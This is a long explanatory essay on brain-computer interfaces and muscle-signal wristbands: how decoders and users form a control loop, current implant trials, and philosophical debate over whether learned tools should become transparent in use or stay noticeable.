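# Machines Used as Part of the Body: Brain-Computer Interfaces, AI Assistance and Human Control

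## How a person and a learning machine form one control loop

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, such as a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. Some BCIs also send signals back into the nervous system. Research on BCIs goes back to the 1970s, and most of it has aimed to help people whose brain signals no longer reach their muscles because of spinal cord injury, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. Related devices measure muscle activity instead, and a few are now sold as consumer electronics.

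Nearly all of these devices depend on a learned system, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. No two brains or bodies produce quite the same signals, so nobody can specify in advance how to translate them into commands. The program has to guess what a particular person means to do, and the person then acts through that guess. Some people who think about this coupling hold that a good tool should vanish from the user's attention, while others hold that a tool that learns has to stay noticeable. Still others want people to merge with AI in order to keep control of it, an idea echoed in the name of the start-up Merge Labs.

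### One command, from intention to correction

In a University of Washington experiment, volunteers tape a strip of electrodes to one forearm and try to keep a blue dot on a moving red one by tensing their muscles (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*). When a volunteer intends to move the dot up, nerve impulses travel down the arm and the muscles contract. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of the contraction, a measurement called electromyography (EMG). *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025), a similar cursor experiment, used 64 recording channels, so the signal at any moment was a list of 64 numbers.

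Next comes the decoder, the algorithm that turns measured signals into a command. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026) puts the simplest version in one line:

*y* = *Du*

Here *u* is the list of measured signals, one number per channel. The result, *y*, is the cursor's velocity, with one number for sideways movement and one for up and down. *D* is the decoder, a table of weights with a row for each number in *y* and a column for each number in *u*. With 64 channels, *D* holds 2 × 64 = 128 weights, and each weight sets how strongly one channel affects the cursor's velocity in one direction.

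Suppose a decoder has only two channels, and the user wants to move the dot straight up. The decoder's sideways row is (1, −1) and its vertical row is (0.5, 0.5). Signals of 4 and 2 give a sideways velocity of 4 − 2 = 2 and a vertical velocity of 2 + 1 = 3, so the dot climbs but drifts to the right. The computer adds this movement to the dot's last position and redraws it. The user sees the drift, eases off the first muscle and tenses the second until both channels read 3. The velocity is then 0 sideways and 3 upwards, as the user intended.

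This is a closed loop because the user sees or feels the result of each command and corrects the next one, without needing to know the weights. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* models the human half of the loop as *u* = *U*(*x*, *ξ*), where *x* is what the task presents (the positions of target and cursor), *ξ* is noise and unmeasured internal states, and *U* is the rule the person's nervous system follows. Engineers can inspect *D* directly, but researchers have to estimate *U* from what the person does.

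Implanted BCIs run the same loop with the firing rates of neurons in place of muscle signals. To fit a decoder, engineers need examples that pair a signal with an intended movement, but a paralysed person cannot supply the movement. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (2018) describes how Flesher and colleagues solved this problem with a robotic hand. Their participant first watched the hand pinch, scoop and grasp while the implant recorded activity in the motor cortex. The participant then took control with the computer's help, and the researchers used this second round to refine the weights. The same BCI also sent signals back to the user, who used it in a task of matching grip force. Many decoders do more than compute *y* = *Du*. The Kalman filter, long a standard choice for implants, also uses past measurements, so a single noisy reading has less effect on the arm. Some devices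 also include a copilot, an AI component that infers the user's goal and adds its own command (shared control).

Engineers cannot judge a decoder from recordings alone, because the user reacts to it. Recorded signals stay the same whatever the decoder does with them. In use, a decoder that makes the cursor faster may also make it overshoot, and the user will start to brake earlier, which changes the signals. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* studied this interaction with three participants in BrainGate2, a trial of implanted BCIs. The researchers varied the cursor's speed and smoothing and the targets' size and distance, and found that a model of each user's corrections could predict performance under settings that had not been used to fit it. They then used the model to design a new speed rule, and two participants reached targets sooner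 with it than with a well-tuned standard decoder. Three people are too few to recommend any particular setting, but the results show that performance depends on the user and the decoder together.

### What the brain expects

Visual feedback is slow, so the brain guides movement partly by prediction. When it issues a command, it uses a forward model to predict what the command will cause, then compares the prediction with what happens. If you lift a milk carton that looks full but is empty, your arm shoots up because your brain set the force for a litre of milk, and you notice the mismatch. When the carton is full, the lift draws no attention because prediction and sensation agree.

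Speech works in the same way. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of BCIs for speech, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) describe evidence that the brain's motor regions carry the expected sound and feel of an utterance as well as the command to produce it, and that mismatches between expected and actual feedback drive corrections. They warn that late or inconsistent feedback can upset these predictions and make control worse. Hearing one's own voice come back late on a bad phone line can have this effect.

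A BCI user's brain, which has spent a lifetime predicting what a hand will do, therefore has to learn to predict what a decoder will do. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) compiles announcements from the implant company Neuralink, which says that participants begin by trying to move a hand, but within minutes stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. This is consistent with the brain's forward model having extended to the cursor, but users' impressions can't establish that it has. Learning is harder if the decoder is adapting to the user at the same time, a process that *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) calls co-adaptation.

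### Kinds of device, and what each one learns

Implanted BCIs get the clearest signals but place the greatest burden on the patient. Arrays that penetrate the cortex can record the firing of neurons at close range. Grids that lie on the surface of the brain sample larger populations and disturb less tissue. Electrodes inside a blood vessel are easier to implant but, as Khajehnejad and colleagues note, give a weaker and less precise signal. In each case the decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movement, speech sound or word. Useful patterns can come from unexpected parts of the brain. A participant known as T15 has electrodes in the part of the cortex that drives speech, yet *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he also uses them to control his computer's pointer by imagining movements. After the researchers added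 this function, he used it for about two hours a day on average.

Scalp BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which records through the skin of the head. This avoids surgery but blurs the signal. In a system by Lee and colleagues, which the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes, a neural network learns to extract useful features from the EEG and a Kalman filter then estimates the intended movement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared one scalp device, the IpsiHand, for people recovering from a stroke. It joins an EEG headset to a powered handpiece that opens and closes when the software detects an attempt to move the weak hand. *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026), a release from the manufacturer, Kandu, reports that in a randomised home trial with 62 people in its main analysis, those using the device improved 4.5 points more on a standard scale of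 arm function than those doing ordinary exercises. The benefit looks real and worthwhile, but because the comparison group exercised without the device, the trial does not show how much of the gain came from decoding the intention and how much from the powered movement.

Wristbands that read muscle signals use the same loop, although they are not strictly BCIs. A command to move a finger reaches the forearm muscles as electrical activity, which sensors can detect at the skin even when the finger barely moves. According to Tech Times' *Meta Smartwatch Due September 23* (2026), a machine-learning model on Meta's band turns patterns in this activity into clicks and scrolls. The model has learned which patterns correspond to which gestures.

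Users of powered prostheses and exoskeletons control a machine they wear instead of a cursor, through signals that may come from muscle or the brain. *MyoGestic* included four people with spinal cord injuries and three with amputations. Less than ten minutes after the researchers explained the experiment, every participant could produce several muscle patterns that the decoder could distinguish, and these patterns could control a virtual hand, a wearable device or a cursor. *An adaptive closed-loop ECoG decoder for long-term and stable bimanual control* (2022) concerns a tetraplegic person's two-handed control of an exoskeleton through electrodes implanted on the surface of the brain, with a decoder that adapts during use.

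Sensory substitution devices work in the opposite direction. They take information that one sense would normally deliver and present it to another, for instance by turning a camera image into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. The classic designs show how far a brain can adapt to a machine that doesn't change. Their translation is fixed and only the user learns, coming with practice to treat the vibrations as objects in front of them.

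### Two meanings of "transparent"

People who call a tool transparent can mean either of two things. Transparency in use means that a skilled user attends to the task and no longer notices the tool. Inspectability is the degree to which someone can find out how a system works and why it did what it did.

A tool can be easy to use without giving its user a way to find out why it did something. One Neuralink participant, P9, said of a new cursor mode that "it just glided where I wanted it to go". The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company had built its new signal-processing models from participants' recordings and held more than 50,000 hours of these recordings by October 2026. P9 can find this mode easy to use and still have no way to find out why the cursor turned left on a given occasion.

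The forearm decoder is the reverse case. The software in these experiments keeps adjusting the 128 weights during use, but their values at any one moment fit on a page, and a patient person can work out by hand why the dot drifted. But a beginner wearing the electrodes will think about little except which muscle to tense. Practice may change that, but publishing the weights would not change how the device feels to use. A pencil is both easy to inspect and easy to use without thinking about it, which may be why these two properties are easily confused. Inspectability also depends on who is examining the device, since a company's engineers may be able to trace an error in a user's movement that the user has no way to examine.

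### Devices and trials in late 2026

The companies closest to selling a BCI in the United States are all still running trials. Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had approved the start of LINK, which the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is the larger study the FDA requires before it authorises a sale. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the approval covers the trial, not the implant, and that the company did not say how many people will take part or for how long. Neuralink says it has had more than 30 participants so far, up from 21 in late January, and its trials span the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates.

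Synchron's Stentrode is an implant that reaches the brain through the jugular vein. Ten volunteers in the United States and Australia received the first version, and six people in an earlier study went a year without a serious device-related event in the brain or blood vessels, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. A trial of a fully wireless second version began in spring 2026, but the company had paused it by November, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which cites reporting by WIRED. Synchron blamed the performance of the lead that carries signals from the Stentrode to the implanted electronics. It said that it had found no safety problem and that it, not the FDA, had decided to pause the trial.

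Paradromics is at an earlier stage and aims to restore speech first. Its first long-term recipient, a 68-year-old woman in Michigan, got her implant in June 2026 and has since talked with her grandchildren by phone through a synthetic voice. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant Turned Her Thoughts* reports that the trial is planned for ten people. In October, Paradromics (2026) announced that the FDA had let it drop a rule that participants live within four hours' drive of a trial site.

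China is furthest along in regulatory approval. On 13 March 2026 its medical products agency approved NEO, an implant by Neuracle Technology and Tsinghua University, and on 13 July a patient at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai received the first commercial one. Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, calls NEO the world's first implantable BCI that doctors can prescribe commercially. The coin-sized device sits outside the dura, the brain's outer membrane, and its decoder drives an air-powered glove that closes the user's hand. People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* says that every trial patient gained some ability to grasp, but mentions no comparison group. Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Neuracle had tested the system in 36 patients and that the approval covers only people who keep some function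 in the upper arm. Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, reports that a second Chinese company, NeuroXess, said on 21 July that its implant for hand movement, which goes beneath the dura, had entered a fast-track review.

The figures for Neuralink, NEO, Paradromics and the first Stentrode add up to roughly eighty people, so most knowledge of living with these implants comes from a very small group.

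Wristbands have no such bottleneck. Meta has sold its Neural Band since 30 September 2025, bundled with its Ray-Ban Display glasses for $799. In September 2026 the company announced the glasses for Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Germany, according to Engadget's *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates including holographic avatar support* (2026). Most buyers could use a touchscreen instead, but the band may also help people who cannot. UploadVR's *Meta & University Of Utah Explore Using Neural Band For Accessibility* describes early tests with people with spinal cord injuries and other motor impairments, whose current alternatives include chin-operated joysticks and breath-operated switches.

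## The case for tools that disappear in use

The idea that a good tool should vanish from its user's attention is much older than the BCI. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger illustrated it with a skilled carpenter, who thinks about the table she is building and hardly at all about the hammer in her hand. A beginner has to work out how the pieces of wood should join and also how to hold the hammer and where to strike. Philosophers call the skilled carpenter's hammer phenomenally transparent, which means the same as transparent in use.

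The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty used an example from perception, in which a blind person who is used to a white cane feels the kerb at the far end of it. A beginner feels the cane shaking in her palm and has to infer that she has reached a kerb. Naeem's *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition* explains the difference with a theory by Grush and Springle. The kerb jolts the cane, the cane presses on the hand, and nerves carry the signal to the brain. At first the brain can interpret the signal only as information about the cane. With practice it learns to interpret the same signal as information about the kerb, and the person is no longer aware of the steps in between.

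People who hold this view want assistive devices to work like the practised user's cane. Someone who has to concentrate on moving a cursor has less attention left for the message she is writing. The philosopher Andy Clark goes further, arguing that a tool used without such concentration can become part of the user's mind.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Clark and Chalmers, begins with the computer game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps at the bottom of the screen. Players can imagine a shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds by button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 in the imagination. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which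 means that players do some of their thinking by pressing it.

Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates the image as fast as the game does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. But the button sets off the same computation, and the obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull. They conclude that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should count as thinking wherever it happens. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

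Clark and Chalmers's main example applies the principle to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even with nothing different inside his head.

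Clark and Chalmers limit which resources count as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and believes what he reads there without stopping to question it. *Memento's Revenge*, a later paper by Clark, applies these conditions of availability, access and trust to other cases. The imagined implant meets them, but a book in Clark's home library does not. Google on a phone also fails, because people don't, or shouldn't, automatically believe what a search returns. Clark and Chalmers also mention that Otto consciously accepted each piece of information before he wrote it down, but they leave open whether a belief requires this. The question matters for learned systems because a BCI user supplies the signals that train the decoder but has never considered any of its weights, let alone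 accepted them.

Many of the obvious objections also apply to Inga. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, and he can't read it in the shower, but a surgeon could damage Inga's memory, and she can't consult it while asleep. The most common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and doesn't believe that the museum is on 53rd Street until he reads it. Clark replies that nobody describes Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. She just uses her memory, and Otto is so used to the notebook that he uses it the same way.

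The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object instead that ink marks have meaning only because people have agreed on one, while brain states need no such agreement. Clark answers that someone who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles is also thinking with a conventional symbol. His example shows that conventional symbols can take part in thinking. It less clearly shows how a symbol nobody is looking at can amount to a belief, as Otto's case requires, and Clark concedes that this is the harder question.

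Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may happen entirely in the brain. Their claim is about what explains behaviour, and it is hard to reject there because nobody could predict where Otto will go without knowing what he has written in his notebook. They suggest that, as a consequence, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Someone who talks to her family through an implant and a laptop is likely to find this less strange than most philosophers did in 1998.

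### Tools that adapt to their users

Otto's notebook changes only when he writes in it, but Clark (2000), in *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, anticipated tools that change on their own. People have always fitted their skills to their tools, he wrote, but once tools continually tailor themselves to their users, "the line between tool and user becomes flimsy indeed." He compared such tools to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential to memory. People don't use their hippocampus the way they use a hammer, because its activity is part of what makes them who they are.

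Clark developed the idea in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). According to Metapsychology's review, he thinks people did not have to wait for implants to become cyborgs, because their abilities have depended on things outside the body at least since they learned to speak. The book also contains the clearest statement of the design ideal, a transparent technology that fits its user's life and abilities so well that it becomes almost invisible in use. An opaque technology, by contrast, keeps tripping the user up and demands attention even in routine work.

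This is the strongest form of the view for BCIs, because it treats the decoder's ability to learn as evidence for the view. Any carpenter can use the same hammer, but a decoder fitted to one woman's neural signals is of little use to anybody else. In that respect it is more like part of her nervous system than a hammer is, provided it stays stable long enough for her brain to learn it.

### What the brain does with a tool

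If this view is right, practice with a tool should leave traces in perception and in the brain. In an early test, reported in *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection* (1969), Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a sensory substitution device by connecting a television camera to a grid of 400 vibrating points in the back of a dental chair. Six blind people learned to recognise everyday objects from the pattern on their backs. Users who steered the camera themselves came to experience the objects as lying in front of them. Control seems to have been essential to this change, because it gave them a closed loop in which they could feel how moving the camera altered the pattern.

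Animal research let scientists look for incorporation in single neurons. Atsushi Iriki and colleagues, in *Coding of Modified Body Schema During Tool Use by Macaque Postcentral Neurones* (1996), trained monkeys to pull food towards themselves with a rake. They recorded from neurons that respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. After about five minutes of raking, many of these neurons also responded to things near the rake. The effect went away when the monkey held the rake without using it. One explanation is that the brain had started to treat the rake as a longer arm. Another is that the monkey was paying attention to the far end of the rake, where the food was. The recordings do not clearly distinguish between the two.

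Dani Clode designed a robotic thumb that sits beside the little finger and that the wearer moves by pressing down with the big toes. In *Robotic Hand Augmentation Drives Changes in Neural Body Representation* (2021), Paulina Kieliba, Tamar Makin and colleagues studied what happens when people gain this extra body part. Twenty people trained with it for five days, in the laboratory and at home. They learned to use it well, even while doing sums or wearing a blindfold, and reported feeling more strongly that it was part of their body. Their ability to do sums while using it is good evidence of transparency in use, since a tool that needed close attention would have interfered with the arithmetic.

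After training, however, brain scans showed that the activity patterns for the wearer's own fingers had become slightly harder to tell apart. The brain's adjustment to the thumb appeared in its representation of the natural hand, which falls well short of showing that it treated the thumb as a sixth finger.

In *Is an Artificial Limb Embodied as a Hand?* (2020), Roni Maimon-Mor and Makin tested whether the brain treats an artificial hand as a hand. They showed pictures of hands, tools and prostheses to people who had lost a hand or been born without one, and to people with two hands, while scanning a visual area that responds differently to hands and to tools. Regular users' response to their own prosthesis was less hand-like than two-handed people's response to a similar one, the opposite of what would be expected if users had incorporated their prostheses as hands. Their response wasn't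 more tool-like either. Prostheses formed a separate category, which was more distinct in people who used a prosthesis more in daily life.

Looking at a picture is different from picking up a cup, so the study can't rule out hand-like processing during movement. But it is evidence against the assumption that the brain must come to treat a device as a natural limb for someone to use it skillfully. A designer could reasonably stop trying to copy the hand and look instead for a shape that people can use without thinking about it.

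### What users say they gain

Gerard Guarniero, who was blind, described his three weeks of training with a tactile vision device in *Experience of Tactile Vision* (1974). Soon after he learned to scan with the camera, the sensations from the device's vibrating pins no longer seemed to be on his back, and he became less and less aware of the pins. He came to sense objects arranged in a space that had a top and bottom and a left and right, but no depth.

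Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, was the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Before that, he used a computer with a stick held in his mouth. A carer had to put the stick in place, he could use it only while sitting upright, and it kept him from speaking normally. In the company's progress update of May 2024, he said that with the implant he could use a computer lying in bed and no longer needed his family at all hours. He has also described going from trying to move his hand to simply imagining the cursor moving, and later Neuralink participants have described a similar change.

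A company chooses which of its participants' remarks to publish, so we can learn little from such accounts about how common the experience is, but they do show why it matters. Much of what Arbaugh values is independence, and he would keep most of it even if he sometimes had to think about the device. Transparency in use also leaves him free to think about something else while he uses it, which people who can move a mouse take for granted.

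### Does the tool have to disappear?

Some philosophers have turned the ideal into a rule that a tool can be part of someone's mind only while that person uses it without noticing it. Clark has relied on this transparency to defend the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but he has also written that experience is "no more than a clue" to whether a mind extends into a tool.

Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, reject the rule. A mechanic can establish that a piston is part of an engine without asking what anyone experiences, and they see no reason why identifying the parts of a mind should be different. They note that researchers have discussed extended cognition in spiders, though nobody knows what, if anything, a spider experiences. They also don't accept the evidence that seems to favour the rule. If a pen breaks halfway through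 a long multiplication, the writer notices it and it stops being part of the calculation, but both happen because the pen is broken.

They think transparency in use seems important because it usually comes with skill. When someone is fluent at long multiplication, we say she can do it and don't mention the pen and paper she needs. If she struggles with them, we notice and hesitate to credit her with the ability at all. On their account, cognition is extended when we can properly credit a person with an ability whose mechanism reaches outside the body.

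Naeem defends the rule by making it more precise. She argues that people use a resource transparently if they don't rely on noticing it in order to use it. A neuroscientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor is aware of her brain, but she doesn't need the picture in order to think, so she is still using her brain transparently. If she used the picture to practise suppressing her alpha waves (a rhythm visible in an EEG), she would be relying on what she noticed. For Naeem, a device that someone has to treat as an object in order to use it is part of the outside world, so it can't be part of that person's mind.

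The tactile vision device is a good test because its users vary widely in skill. A beginner using a version worn on the forehead feels a buzz and infers that there is a chair in front of her. An experienced user just perceives the chair. On both accounts, the device is a candidate for being part of the experienced user's mind but not the beginner's. On Naeem's account, this is because the beginner relies on noticing the buzz, and on Smart and colleagues' account, it is because she isn't yet good at finding chairs.

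Suppose the experienced user walks up to a mirror and uses the device to perceive the device itself on her forehead. A rule against noticing the tool would imply that it stopped being part of her mind when she reached the mirror and became part of it again when she turned away, although she was using it the same way throughout. Naeem uses this case to show that her version of the rule avoids this absurdity, since the user notices the device without relying on noticing it. Smart and colleagues avoid it too, because the user can still find her way around the room.

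The two standards give different results for another kind of user. Suppose someone avoids every chair as quickly and surely as the experienced user, but still feels each buzz and works out from it where the chair is. By the standard of Smart and colleagues, she can locate furniture and the device is part of the mechanism that lets her do it, but by Naeem's standard, however fast she is, she is reading an instrument.

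Smart and colleagues better explain which parts locate the chair, because the user's experience has no bearing on that. Naeem's account is more useful for understanding where a person feels that she ends and the world begins. Guarniero described a shift in that boundary when he said that the sensations had left his back. But that feeling is weak evidence about what is doing the thinking, so transparency in use looks more like a sign of skill than a requirement for extending the mind.

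Both accounts imply that a device can remain part of a user's mind even when she looks at it or checks how it is working, as long as her ordinary use doesn't depend on looking. Designers can therefore make a device transparent in use without hiding how it works. This doesn't answer Michael Wheeler's objection that smart machines should sometimes intrude on their users' attention.

### Clark on generative AI

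Language models are the hardest tools to reconcile with the condition of trust. *Extended Mind* theorists were thinking of a notebook, which Otto could believe because he had written it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) states that people working with AI go wrong mainly by accepting its answers automatically. Someone who uses a language model well will therefore question it, so by the 1998 conditions she is consulting the model, as she might consult another person, and has not extended her mind into it. The paper prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", which does not require automatic trust. The term comes with warnings that an adaptive tool can make its user dependent on it, weaken the ability it extends, or be used to manipulate her.

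Clark nevertheless thinks that AI can become part of the mind. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he calls for a safeguard named extended cognitive hygiene, which *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as a set of critical habits for making sure that the thinking people hand over adds to their abilities and does not erode them. For example, a researcher can get an AI to convert units and keep her judgement, but she starts to give up that judgement if she lets the AI decide which questions matter.

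Clark gave Frankel (2025) more practical advice in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*. He recommends thinking about a subject before asking an AI about it, and trusting the AI a little less, as one might a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". He would double-check its results even when it is only gathering public information. He also worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

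This advice is hard to follow while also meeting the condition of trust that Clark set for Otto. A person can do both by first testing an AI thoroughly and then no longer checking every answer on the kinds of task it has proved good at. People come to rely on a new pair of glasses or a new colleague in much the same way. But this trust depends on the AI continuing to behave as it did during testing, and a system that keeps learning may not.

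Clark's precautions are also harder to apply to a BCI than to a chatbot. Someone who asks a language model for a paragraph can read it before using it, but a BCI decoder produces a new cursor movement many times a second, and each one has happened by the time the user can judge it. She can test the decoder before she starts and look into its mistakes afterwards, but while she is steering she has little choice except to trust it.

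## The case for keeping learned tools noticeable

Having to trust a white cane in this way does little harm. In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) thinks such trust can do real harm when the tool contains a neural network, a system that learns patterns from data. He wants designers to make some of these tools easier to notice.

### How an error goes unnoticed

Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, agrees that skilled users stop noticing a tool while they use it, and he thinks this can happen with sophisticated tools as well as hammers. One example is North Sense, a small device that attaches to the chest with piercings and vibrates when the wearer faces magnetic north. A member of the company behind it said that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations, although the device was working. Wheeler expects something similar of a "cognitive assistant" patented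 by James Kozloski of IBM. It would monitor its owner's day, learn her routines and predict what information she needs next. She would probably notice the assistant if it talked to her, but if it displayed the information on her glasses, she might come to use the information without noticing where it came from.

Wheeler's next premise is that learned systems sometimes categorize things differently from the people who use them. He relies on work by Szegedy and colleagues, who altered pictures of cars so slightly that a person would see no difference, and found that a network trained to recognize cars no longer classified them as cars. Engineers can add altered pictures to the training data, but Wheeler suspects that the same problem will then turn up somewhere else. This is indirect evidence about BCIs, because the researchers altered the pictures to fool the network, and nobody designs a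 patient's neural signals that way. Still, it shows that a network can do well on ordinary examples without having learned quite what people mean by "car".

If both premises are right, someone can act on classifications she doesn't share without knowing it. Wheeler worries most about gradual changes, such as shifts in how she classifies other people, because she might notice them too late to correct them. He adds that if the tool counts as part of her mind, its classifications are among her unconscious beliefs, and other people could judge her for them as they would for any other prejudice. He concludes that designers should sometimes give up transparency in use, though he doesn't object to it in simple tools without this risk. If only unnoticed tools could be part of a user's mind, following his advice would also keep a tool from being part of it, but Smart and colleagues give good reasons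 to reject that rule.

How much his argument matters for a device depends on whether the user has some other way to spot a mistake. She can see a cursor drift left when she meant it to go up, but a label that wrongly marks a food as healthy looks like any other label. A copilot can make both kinds of mistake. She will notice if it steers her to an icon she didn't want, but if she was still undecided between two icons, she may never learn that the copilot made the choice for her.

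### Between transparency and intrusion

Wheeler wants tools to stay noticeable without constantly interrupting people. The architect Usman Haque has proposed buildings that adapt to their occupants through a kind of conversation, in which people can compare their own view of a space with the categories the building's software has formed. Wheeler suspects most people don't want to argue with their technology. He would prefer something like ordinary music, which attracts attention without making people feel that something has gone wrong. He contrasts this with the flattened versions of popular songs that the Muzak Corporation piped into American workplaces to keep workers' energy steady. The company meant people to hear these versions without listening to them.

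In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler offers the road sign as a more practical model. A driver looking for Edinburgh Castle sees a sign for it pointing down a road to the right, and she turns. She has noticed the sign without interrupting her driving, and if she had thought the castle was to the left, she can ask whether she or the sign is wrong.

His evidence that a machine could work like this is a device built by Kalnikaitė and colleagues that clips onto a supermarket trolley and reads barcodes. A row of lights shows how far a product has travelled, the colour of the lights shows whether it is organic, and a simple face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers found the device easy to use and said it didn't disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down. When the face was neutral or unhappy, they scanned more alternatives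 than when it was smiling.

For Wheeler, this suggests that the shoppers were aware enough of the device to assess it critically. But they seem to have been reconsidering the food, since a shopper who looks for another brand because the device shows an unhappy face has presumably trusted the device. To test Wheeler's claim, the researchers would have had to make the device wrong some of the time and count how often shoppers noticed. Wheeler calls the idea speculative.

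It is also hard to decide who should get the reminders. In an experiment by Reicherts and Rogers, people without expert knowledge explored data with a charting program while a hidden person, posing as software, guided their choice of chart. Reicherts and Rogers concluded that such prompting suits unfamiliar or open-ended problems, while an ordinary point-and-click interface suits people who know what they are looking for. Yet practised users on familiar tasks are the most likely to stop noticing a tool, so they most need prompts as a safeguard even though they least need them as help with the task.

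### When looking doesn't help

A BCI could apply the road-sign model with a cursor that changes colour whenever the copilot adds its own command. The user would then know that she was getting help, but not why the copilot had picked that target. A user stops noticing a learned system, and when a mistake draws her attention back to it, she can't find out what caused the mistake. As Wheeler acknowledges, engineers understand the procedure that trains a neural network but often can't say why the trained network gives a particular answer. An interface may therefore have no reasons to display alongside the answer.

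A cane user only stops paying attention to the cane, and she can easily start again. If the cane feels wrong, she can run a hand along it and find the crack.

Most people couldn't explain a calculator's circuits, but they know what it is supposed to compute. Anyone who doubts that 17 × 24 is 408 can work it out on paper or try another calculator.

The correct output of a neural-network decoder is the movement the user intended, which only she knows directly. She can tell that the cursor went the wrong way, but not whether the fault was in her signals, the decoder or the copilot. Each weight had a plain meaning in the two-channel decoder described earlier, but looking at the weights of a large network won't help her much, because the effect of each one depends on many others. If the decoder keeps adapting, its weights may also have changed since the mistake. Engineers can learn something about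 the cause by replaying recorded signals and seeing which changes alter the output, but a replay doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the changed output.

### Tools that do some of the choosing

A tool can also work exactly as its makers intended and still change what its user does. In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold object to treating people and AI as separate systems whose goals need aligning, because much AI has no independence and serves as someone's cognitive tool. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes an AI extender as a system so tightly coupled with a person's thinking that removing it would take away the ability it provides. Watches, glasses and apps can be AI extenders.

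Some dependence, one of the risks already mentioned, follows from the definition of an extender, because a tool only qualifies if its user would lose something without it. Dependence is not always a reason to refuse an extender. According to *Hallucinating with AI*, the same two authors see extenders as promising support for people with Alzheimer's disease, who would depend on something or somebody anyway. Manipulation is harder to accept in exchange for help, and it is also the risk that users are least likely to detect themselves.

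Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a user's experience is a poor guide to whether an action is entirely her own. With a passive tool, all the purpose in an action comes from the user, so smooth action is a sign that the tool is responding only to her. They contrast this with a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. She can feel completely absorbed in playing while the racket anticipates and alters her strokes on a scale she isn't fully aware of, so transparency in use no longer shows that a stroke was all hers.

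Their term "midtended" combines "intended" and "extended". Cognition is midtended when a generative system's contributions become part of how someone intentionally makes something, and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. They classify cases partly by the size of the pieces the machine supplies. Someone who asks for a whole picture and gets it a few seconds later is doing something closer to conversation. Midtended cognition involves smaller pieces, such as single words or notes that arrive while the person is still composing. They put neural implants at the far end of the scale, where a system would intervene in the brain's own activity, and think it lucky that the public can't yet buy such a system. China's NEO implant is now on sale, but it is used to close a glove, which is very different from helping someone compose.

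Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the output of such a system "purpose-structured", without claiming that the system has purposes of its own. Their example is stop signs, which people place to prevent crashes. An AI trained on enough traffic data could lay out the signs for a new city, and the layout would serve that purpose although the AI had no wish to prevent crashes. The output can serve a company's purposes in the same way. They imagine a diner who can't decide on a wine for her fish until her smart glasses whisper a name. The wine suits her taste and the meal, but so would two others on the list, and the producer of this one has paid for the recommendation.

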